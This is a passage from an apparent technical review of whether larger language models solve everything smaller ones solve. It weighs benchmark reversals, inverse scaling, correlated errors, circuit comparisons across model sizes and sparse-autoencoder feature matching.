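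Because fine-tuned versions that share a pretraining run are not independent, Zhong and colleagues combined the five versions of each pretrained model for their main result, leaving ten independent models per size. LARGE's accuracy was lower than MINI's by 0.4 or more on 4.22% of the MNLI items, while the reshuffled groups showed such a gap on 0.35%. This implies that at least 3.9% of the items were real reversals, while overall accuracy rose by about 10 points. On 0.48% of the items, all ten MINI models were right and all ten LARGE models were wrong, which would almost never happen by chance. Between BASE and LARGE, at least 1.2% of the items were real reversals.

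Size seems to have a consistent effect on individual items. The estimated share of reversals was higher when the two models differed more in size. Among items with similar accuracy at the middle size, MEDIUM, those on which accuracy had risen from MINI to MEDIUM tended to improve again from MEDIUM to LARGE.

Some of the reversals came from mislabelled test items, on which a correct answer is marked wrong. The first author checked items on which MINI led by at least 0.9, mixed with other items, without knowing which were which. The check also covered QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and SST-2, a test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

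| Task | Reversed items with a clearly correct label | Other items with a clearly correct label |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% |
| QQP | 60% | 87% |
| SST-2 | 55% | 88% |

Only about 10% of the labels on reversed items were plainly wrong, and the rest were debatable or hard to judge. Items with a lead of at least 0.9 made up 0.91% of MNLI, so roughly 0.6% of MNLI items had both an extreme reversal and a sound label. These few items are enough to refute the claim that the larger of these models solves every problem the smaller one solves. Prompting cannot explain the reversals, because both sizes had the same kind of fine-tuning on the same task.

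Reversals, the items that MINI gets right and LARGE gets wrong, are weak evidence that LARGE lost an ability, because a model can get an item right for a bad reason. If MINI judged sentence pairs mostly by how many words they share, it would be right on some items where a more careful method goes wrong. A lost ability should show up as a group of related items that MINI solves and LARGE fails. Zhong and colleagues read the correctly labelled reversals and found no such pattern.

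### One model per size

The original BERT-Large has about 340 million parameters, and pretraining ten copies of a modern generative model would be extremely expensive. Later comparisons mostly use one model of each size, so their counts of problems that only the smaller model solves still include noise.

A study of how small models can train larger ones gives enough figures to fill in the whole table. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. Their averages over the 12 pairs imply:

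| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 76.3% | 10.0% |
| Large model wrong | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The larger model failed about one in 27 (3.7%) of the items that the smaller one solved. Changing the fine-tuning seed in BERT could produce a rate of about 4%, so there may be no real reversals, although the tasks and models differ.

Goel and colleagues also trained the large models on the small models' answers instead of the correct ones. The retrained models solved 42.2% of the test items that the small models had solved and the large ones had missed. Goel and colleagues conclude that this training transferred knowledge the large models lacked. Some of these successes could also be luck, since any retrained model will solve some items its predecessor missed. Under either explanation, the larger models could solve many of these items.

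Total scores are less informative, because they do not show which problems each model solved. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares six developers' larger and smaller models on medical questions. The larger models led by 8.7 points on average, but on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, DeepSeek's smaller model scored 77.8% and its larger one 76.0%. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of each score would be about 1.9 points, so this difference could be due to chance.

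Problems that only the larger model solves need the same caution. *Blind Spots* reports that small models find correct solutions to more computer-terminal tasks when they get more attempts, so a single failure doesn't show that a small model can't solve a task. By contrast, *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) reports that two smaller models tended to make their first mistake at the same stage in every run, and treats this as proof that they lack an ability. The consistency rules out noise, but a fixed habit that another prompt would change could produce the same pattern.

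*SURGE* (2025) tests whether models can predict what a program will do without running it. On one group of programs, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters beat one with 14 billion. Researchers read the models' reasoning and found that the small model's was sketchy but followed the program's main logic. The large model reasoned at greater length but misread details such as a "less than or equal to" condition.

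### Long answers and short ones

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters were right more often than those with at least 70 billion. The average gap on these problems was 28.4 percentage points.

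Hakim attributes the large models' failures to over-long answers. On these problems, the large models wrote 202 tokens on average and the small ones 127. Hakim then gave the 115 problems again to three small and four large models, with three kinds of prompt. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words on mathematics problems, and for a letter and one sentence on multiple-choice questions.

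| Prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Shorter answers closed two thirds of the gap between the large and small models and reversed the ranking on two of the five tests. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the large models went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead, and on the science questions from MMLU, from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead. But only 13 of the 115 problems came from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. Four large models give 52 answers to the 13 GSM8K problems, so a lead of 7.7 points is about four answers.

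The study's controls are weak. Its text reports 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but its model list has four, all from Meta's Llama family. The study ran each model once and did not measure how much results vary between random seeds. If each of four models solves a problem with probability 0.9, there is a 34% chance that at least one fails, which lowers the group's score to 75% or less. An unknown share of the 115 reversals is therefore noise. Two of the four "large" models in the retest, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's cutoff.

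Retesting the models on problems selected because they had failed them also tends to favor any new prompt. The models always picked their most likely next token, so the unrestricted prompt should reproduce the original failures. Any new wording could change the answers, and scores will tend to rise on problems the models had failed by chance. Hakim did not include a reworded prompt with no length limit, which would have measured this effect.

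The brief prompt also changed the format. The unrestricted multiple-choice prompt ended with "Answer:" and had no instruction to give a letter. The evaluation stopped every response at 512 tokens, and the scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find an answer. So some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. The results on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, are consistent with this. Its unrestricted prompt already included an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim instead suggests that BoolQ questions need more elaboration.

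Missing answers can be common enough to matter. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested models with matching limits on output length. On mathematics problems, 52 of 450 responses from Qwen models and 7 of 300 from DeepSeek models contained no usable answer.

These flaws leave the role of length uncertain, but they matter less for whether larger models can solve what smaller ones solve. With the same parameters and no hint of the solution, the large models solved about two thirds of the problems that had been chosen because they failed them. They therefore had the ability to solve those problems, whether length, format or luck made the difference. The remaining third could include problems they lack the ability to solve, but nobody tried enough prompts to find out.

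Longer responses are a plausible reason why larger models fail some problems that smaller ones solve. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer. Hakim suspects that large models learn to respond at length in the last stage of training, when human raters reward thorough answers. That would be a change in their default behaviour.

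### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Researchers had been collecting examples of inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow, for some years. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered up to $100,000 for a convincing one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions, of which 11 won a third prize and none met the criteria for a higher one. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in every winning task, so wrong labels don't explain the falling scores.

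One prize-winning task asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a deliberate mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They attribute other failures of larger models to imitating bad patterns in the training text, following misleading examples in the prompt, or doing an easier task that resembles the real one.

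Inserting "not" into ordinary exam questions produces that last kind of confusion. A small model answers at random, while a somewhat larger one gives the correct answer to the original question, as if the "not" were absent, and so scores below chance. This decline is not evidence against containment, because the small model never solved the task.

Several of the declines reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and declined steadily on four. When the prompt included one solved example, scores on those four either stayed flat or fell and then rose.

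Wei and colleagues propose that medium-sized models are capable enough to be distracted by the easier task, and that the largest can ignore it. They did not test this explanation. The recovery was also often partial, and on some tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. But the effect of one example is hard to explain if the models lacked the ability. The copying task gives a simpler reason to doubt that the ability was missing, since a model that can correct a misspelling can surely also reproduce it.

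### Whether stronger models make the same errors

The size of the small-only cell depends on how far two models' errors coincide. One measure of this, which Goel and colleagues take as their starting point, is error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If a larger model is 90% accurate, a smaller one is 70% accurate, and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The statistic k is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. The smaller model alone solves 7% of the items at k = 0, 3.6% at k = 0.2, and none at k = 0.41, the highest value these accuracies allow.

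Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model favors and how strongly. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same result with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a collection of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or of similar size, and higher still when both models were accurate.

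The pattern extends beyond general exams. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. But the models did not all fail the same questions. The best of the 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while 98.4% were answered correctly by at least one model. Weaker models must therefore have solved most of the questions that the best one missed, although with 14 models answering, some of those correct answers will have been guesses.

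None of this evidence directly measures whether larger models solve every problem that smaller ones solve. Kim and colleagues look only at questions that both models fail, which excludes those that only the smaller model solves. Goel and colleagues compare models of similar accuracy, so their trend does not show how a strong model's errors relate to a weak one's. Mislabelled questions may also inflate the agreement, because two strong models that both give the true answer will appear to share an error.

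Shared errors are also weak evidence of shared methods. Models that work similarly should make similar mistakes, but two models can choose the same plausible wrong answer using different methods, just as two networks can add correctly using different algorithms.

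## Whether the circuits of small models recur in larger ones

To test functional or structural containment, researchers have to look inside both networks. They usually start with a circuit known from a small model and look for its parts in a larger one. The sixth head in layer 9 of one network has no special connection with the sixth head in layer 9 of another, so researchers compare what the heads do. Models of about 100 million parameters already do well on the task with the longest record of such comparisons.

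### The indirect-object circuit

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

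A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The circuit does this in three steps.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that this token has occurred before, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal by another route, by finding the position just after the first "John".
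2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) attend to the second "John" and bring its signal over. The signal changes the queries of later heads so that they match both positions of "John" poorly.
3. Name-mover heads, also at the last token, attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" blocked, most of their weight falls on "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

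To check the third step, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the parameters that determine what a head copies. For the name-mover heads, the same name was among the five most likely output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test doesn't depend on a head's position in the network, so researchers can use it on other models.

The full circuit has 26 heads and is more complicated than the rule. Two "negative" name movers lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Several backup heads start copying names only when the regular name movers are disabled. The circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP blocks kept running when the researchers tested the circuit, and the model could not do the task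 when they disabled all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

### The same roles at other sizes

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports that GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small, has every kind of head that Wang and colleagues had described. But while the negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, the one in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers only that name's logit. It therefore contributes to the right answer, more than any other head does. The two models would have looked alike if the comparison had only counted heads that lower the logit of what they attend to.

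Tigges and colleagues made the most thorough comparison across sizes. They searched for circuits with at least 80% faithfulness in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
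| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

By the end of training, every model except the smallest did about equally well on each task. This includes the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which would have taken too much compute to search for circuits.

For the indirect-object task, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step depends on the expected heads. For example, if cutting all input to the name movers lowers the model's preference for "Mary" by 2.0, and cutting only the input from the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.5, the S-inhibition heads account for 75% of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the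 task. The same broad algorithm therefore accounts for most of the measured effect in models that differ about 17-fold in size. Components without the expected role still contribute a good part of some steps, and that part could differ between sizes.

The models also had copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared. In Pythia, these heads help by lowering the logit of "John", as the negative head in GPT-2 medium does. They do so even in the 160-million-parameter model, which is close in size to GPT-2 small, so the difference between the two GPT-2 models may have little to do with size.

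The one clear exception to the common pattern is the 160-million-parameter model, whose circuit has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. The larger models have both kinds of head, so they have the smaller model's route and another one, as functional containment predicts. Tigges and colleagues measured the two kinds of head together, so confirming this would require measuring separately how much the larger models still depend on the induction heads.

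### Roles that pass from head to head

The Pythia developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so Tigges and colleagues could also follow the circuits as they formed. The heads appeared after similar amounts of text at every size. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, models did not learn the tasks any faster. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues point out that the similar timing fits the idea that models learn skills in a common order.

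The heads that made up a circuit changed after it formed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 was a name mover by 4 billion tokens of training but abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that role just as a head six layers later took over. Throughout, the model's performance hardly changed, and the expected heads continued to account for about the same share of each step.

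If attention heads change roles during a single model's training, the lack of a head-by-head match between a small model and a larger one is weak evidence that the two work differently. Circuits in larger models also changed between checkpoints, though less than those in smaller models.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Choosing a name takes several steps but little that most people would call reasoning. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied a task that comes closer. (This Kim is not the one who studied correlated errors.) The prompt is a syllogism such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the model succeeds if it gives C a higher logit than B. In GPT-2 medium, they found four stages:

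1. Early heads favor the wrong answer, B, because the words "All A are" were followed by B earlier in the prompt.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect that B has occurred before.
3. A head in layer 11 attends from C to the second B and writes a signal against B at C's position.
4. Later heads carry this information from C's position to the end of the prompt, where the prediction shifts from B to C.

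The circuit corrects a bad first guess rather than applying a rule of logic directly. It also seems to share parts with the indirect-object circuit. Head 1 in layer 19, which suppresses the words it attends to in this circuit, has the same number as the head that Merullo and colleagues found most important for suppressing "John" in the same model.

When Kim and colleagues patched the other GPT-2 sizes, they saw similar patterns, with more heads contributing in the larger models. In GPT-2 small, which rarely solved the task, part of the pattern ran in reverse. The other families varied more:

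| Model | Syllogisms solved (letters only) | Pattern compared with GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 19% | Erratic |
| Pythia 160M | 0% | Erratic |
| Pythia 410M | 99% | Similar |
| Pythia 1B | 30% | Similar |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | Similar |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | Suppresses B at the last token instead |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | Suppresses B at the last token instead |

The two smallest Pythia models have no working circuit to look for in the larger ones.

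The comparison between the 410-million- and one-billion-parameter models matters more. The larger model fails most of the syllogisms that the smaller one solves, even though Kim and colleagues put both in the group with a compatible circuit. One possible reason is that the larger model has fewer layers and heads. Another is that its early push towards B is stronger. The comparison shows that models with similar patching patterns can give very different answers. It doesn't establish that the larger model lacks the ability, because it used a single type of prompt and one model of each size.

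World knowledge can also override the circuit. The heads that Kim and colleagues identified using problems written with letters were enough to restore GPT-2 medium's performance on true premises, but not on false ones such as "All people are blond". The largest GPT-2 model did worse on problems written with letters and better on those written with ordinary words, and they suspect that its greater knowledge interferes with the letter problems. A larger model could therefore use the same method as a smaller one and still solve fewer of the same problems.

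### A 70-billion-parameter model

The largest model in these comparisons is Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, which require a model to identify the right answer and output the letter next to it. Chinchilla did this for 68% of the questions. A model of the same family with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters. On a made-up version that required no knowledge, only the largest of three model sizes beat guessing.

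Lieberum and colleagues traced 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter to 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its MLP blocks. Some of these are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and copy it. These heads' queries seem to combine two features, one for being an answer label and one for being the first, second, third or fourth item in a list. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this description explained only part of what the heads did.

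These heads copy a letter much as name movers copy a name. The large model may therefore have built a new ability partly from a kind of head that small models also have, though Lieberum and colleagues did not compare the heads across sizes. The smaller Chinchilla models cannot do the task, so they have no circuit for it that the larger one could contain. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard for a network. This fits the interference-based account of rare tasks.

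### How far two circuits for one task can differ

If the circuits found in two models look different, whether the difference means anything depends on how much circuits for the same task differ within one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The search for circuits tested connections one at a time and removed those that hardly affected the output. It was run on five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies and three fresh samples for each, and produced 75 circuits.

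The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Between circuits found by two searches of the same model with words of similar frequency, the index averaged 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. In the largest, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on another search's test data as on its own. In the four larger models, the connections that recurred in at least three of the five frequency conditions were nearly as accurate by themselves as the full circuits.

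Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many different subgraphs can carry out the same computation and that a search picks one of them. Their tests can detect real differences between circuits. When they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, neither rule's circuits worked for the other rule. On the copying task, the stable part of the circuits contained a disproportionate share of previous-token and induction heads in every model above 70 million parameters. So the two-layer mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described recurs at four sizes, along with connections that vary between searches.

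The circuit sizes from the same experiment seem to contradict those of Tigges and colleagues. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Pythia model | Heads and MLP blocks | Possible connections | Share kept in the circuit | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 |
| 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 |
| 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 |
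| 1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 |
| 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 |

The share of possible connections kept in the circuit falls from about 30% in the smallest model in the table to about 3% in the largest. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits, but they counted the components in a circuit, not the share of connections. In their data, the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. A circuit can grow while its share of connections falls, because every component can receive input from all those in earlier layers, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. From the smallest model to the largest, components increase 8-fold, possible connections 61-fold and the connections kept between 5- and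 6-fold.

Parameter count does not directly drive either trend. The 410-million- and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same number of components, because the second is only wider, and the one-billion-parameter model has fewer components than the 160-million-parameter one. Harsher pruning may also partly explain the smaller circuit at 1.4 billion parameters. The cutoff for removing a connection was 2.5 times as high as at 410 million, and the circuit matched the full model's output less closely.

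The correlations that Tigges and colleagues report are based on at most six model sizes. With six data points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in five. Their search also stopped at 5% of a model's connections, which allows far more components in a large model than in a small one. In any case, counting components doesn't distinguish a larger circuit that adds to the smaller model's method from one that spreads the same method over more heads.

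### Components that every task needs

Two models can also seem to share a circuit when they only share general-purpose components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) searched for circuits in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, the indirect-object task and school science questions. The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 when compared by attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task overlapped less, with an index of 0.23.

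Removing a task's own circuit did only slightly more damage than removing another task's circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with the search method that Tigges and colleagues used and 5.4 with the other method. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was the exception. When the researchers removed the components specific to it, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

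In circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Heads and MLP blocks are therefore too coarse to separate tasks, and single neurons vary too much between examples to describe a task.

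This weakens any claim that a larger model contains a smaller one's circuit if the claim relies on both models needing certain components, because nearly every task might need them. It matters less if researchers also test what the components do. Merullo and colleagues studied a second task in GPT-2 medium, in which the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and has to say what color the pencil is. Of the 32 most important heads for the two tasks combined, 25 (78%) were important for both. The model answered only 49.6% of the color questions correctly, and its inhibition heads were active but did not single out the wrong colors. When the researchers made four heads act as they do in the indirect-object circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed in the way that circuit predicts. This result is much better evidence that the two tasks share a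 method than the 78% overlap is.

### Attention type and an abrupt change in Qwen2.5

Differences in design can matter more than differences in size. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 saves memory by using grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the two families by disabling each model's heads, most important first, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. For factual recall, the table uses facts that all three models in a family knew.

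| Model | Indirect object | Copying after a repeated token | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | no measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor of how concentrated a circuit is than parameter count. But the comparison is uneven because disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once, so part of the concentration comes from the counting method. The families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The results in the copying column also depend on the test, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia 160M solved at least 92.9% of their own copying problems, which repeat five words instead of one.

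The most direct evidence on whether larger models contain the circuits of smaller ones is an abrupt change within the Qwen2.5 family. Disabling all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual recall by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 97% in the one with 1.5 billion and 93% in the one with 7 billion. The most important head was in the first layer of the two larger models but in a later layer of the smallest. Venkatesh calls this change a phase transition. If the larger models do look up facts differently, they lack one of the smaller model's circuits.

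The evidence doesn't go that far. All later layers work on what the first layer produces, so disabling it could ruin almost any task, and in the two larger models it was also the bottleneck for the indirect-object task. We would expect this from general machinery of the kind Li and Subramani describe. The experiment identified components that recall depends on but did not trace how any of the models finds a fact. It covers one model at each of three sizes, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how many heads it takes to break recall in the smallest, eight in the text and one in the table. Kim and colleagues saw the same syllogism pattern in the two Qwen2.5 models on either side of the supposed transition.

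### What a matching role proves

A head in a larger model has a matching role if it passes the same test as its counterpart in the smaller model and the answer depends on it. Finding such heads is good evidence for functional containment at the level of the three-step rule. Two models that fit the rule could still differ in their details, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. For example, the signal from the S-inhibition heads could block a name by its position ("not the second name") or by its identity ("not John"), and either would give the right answer in ordinary sentences.

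Patching can distinguish a signal based on position from one based on identity. A researcher can take the signal from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and insert it into "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the signal is based on position, it blocks the first name, which is now Mary, and the answer changes to "John". If it is based on identity, it still blocks John, and the answer stays "Mary". If a small and a large model respond in the same way, they share an intermediate result and not just a description. Tigges and colleagues took a step in this direction by counting a head as an S-inhibition head only if removing its information about position, but not about the word itself, weakened the right answer and drew the name movers' attention away from it.

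Structural containment is harder to test because nobody has a standard way to pair the components of networks with different shapes. Within one model, researchers can list the heads in two circuits and count how many appear in both. But Pythia 160M has 144 heads and Pythia 2.8B has 1,024, and the architecture doesn't determine which ones correspond. If researchers pair heads by role, the overlap only measures how well the roles match. One name mover head in the small model might also correspond to three in the large model that share its work, or to only one function of a head that has two.

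A stricter test would match heads between the small and large models on one task, then check whether the same matches hold on another. For example, if one head in the small model corresponds to two heads in the large one on the indirect-object task, the same two heads should take its place on the color task. None of these studies includes this test. They also don't include a second small model trained with a different seed as a baseline, so a difference such as the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia 160M could come from chance rather than size.

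### The bias from choosing easy tasks

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do and on which model size makes little difference to final performance. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms, and that their results come from a single model family.

Containment is a claim about the tasks that small models can do, but researchers test it on an unusual subset of them. The indirect-object and agreement tasks have one obvious rule, a one-word answer and many examples in ordinary text, and researchers had already found interpretable circuits for them. If a small model has fully learned such a rule, a larger model would gain little from learning a different one.

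A larger model is more likely to have replaced a smaller model's method on tasks where the smaller model does better than guessing but still makes many mistakes, such as when it adds without carrying. Circuit studies tend to leave these cases out because a circuit is hard to find when the model often fails. Researchers have therefore compared models on the tasks where functional containment was most likely to hold. A harder test would take a small model that gets perhaps 60% of sums right and check whether the intermediate results that influence its answers also influence the larger model's.

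## Whether the features of small models recur in larger ones

Researchers can also compare what two models represent without identifying the components responsible. To test whether the larger model contains the smaller one's features, they need a list of each model's features and a rule for deciding when two features match, and the result depends a good deal on both.

### Neurons rarely match, even at the same size

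Neurons are the easiest units to compare because each network's architecture already defines them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seeds, running them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

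With nearly 100,000 candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. The researchers therefore set a baseline by repeating the search with each layer's neurons replaced by random mixtures of them. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia 160M.

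These figures compare models of the same size trained from different seeds, so they don't show whether neurons recur across sizes. Gurnee and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open because Pythia 160M has a lower share of them than GPT-2 small, which is close to it in size.

The universal neurons often have a clear meaning. Some respond to words starting with a particular letter, and others to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of them stay universal in later stages of training, and that disabling them significantly raises the loss.

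When two models of the same size are trained on the same text, almost none of the neurons in one match neurons in the other. We therefore can't learn anything about the effect of size from finding the same mismatch between a small model and a larger one. Superposition is a likely reason for the mismatch, because the directions that represent features need not line up with individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

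Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc × x + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × f + b_dec

f lists how strongly each entry is active, and σ sets most of these strengths to zero. In one common version, σ keeps only the k largest. Training makes the reconstruction as close to x as possible while keeping f mostly zeros. W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec are the trained parameters.

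The entries are called latents. Each latent has a direction in the model's activations and a strength on each token. Researchers label a latent by reading the text where it is strongest. On a token inside a French quotation, for example, the autoencoder might represent the activation as 3.1 × "French" plus 1.4 × "open quotation mark" plus a few smaller terms.

Latents match across models better than neurons do. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained with different seeds. The median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

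However, a latent is only an estimate of a feature. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained separately on the same data can learn quite different latents. A latent with no match in a larger model may therefore be an artifact of one autoencoder's training rather than a feature the larger model lacks.

### Pairing latents by correlation

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the sparse autoencoder latents of Pythia 70M with those of Pythia 160M, and the latents of Google's Gemma 2 2B with those of Gemma 2 9B. They paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations on the same text correlated most with its own.

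They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents shared none of their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

The researchers next tested whether the remaining latents were arranged in similar ways. SVCCA, one of their measures, rotates and stretches two sets of directions to align them as closely as possible, then averages the correlations. For the middle layers of the two Gemma models, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same latents were paired at random. A stricter measure, of whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The similarity is clearly not accidental, but the distances between latents agree much less than one would expect from the SVCCA score.

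The 20% does not estimate how many of the smaller model's features the larger one contains. Two models may well represent a comma in the same way, but the filters discard that match. They also discard cases where several latents in the small model correspond to one in the large model, which feature containment allows. And the first step always produces a pair, however weak the correlation. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how many pairs pass the same filters when two small models differ only in their seeds.

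The Pythia comparison also had little data on rare features. It used 30,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times. If small models drop the rarest features, models of different sizes are most likely to differ in those features.

### Translating activations from one model to another

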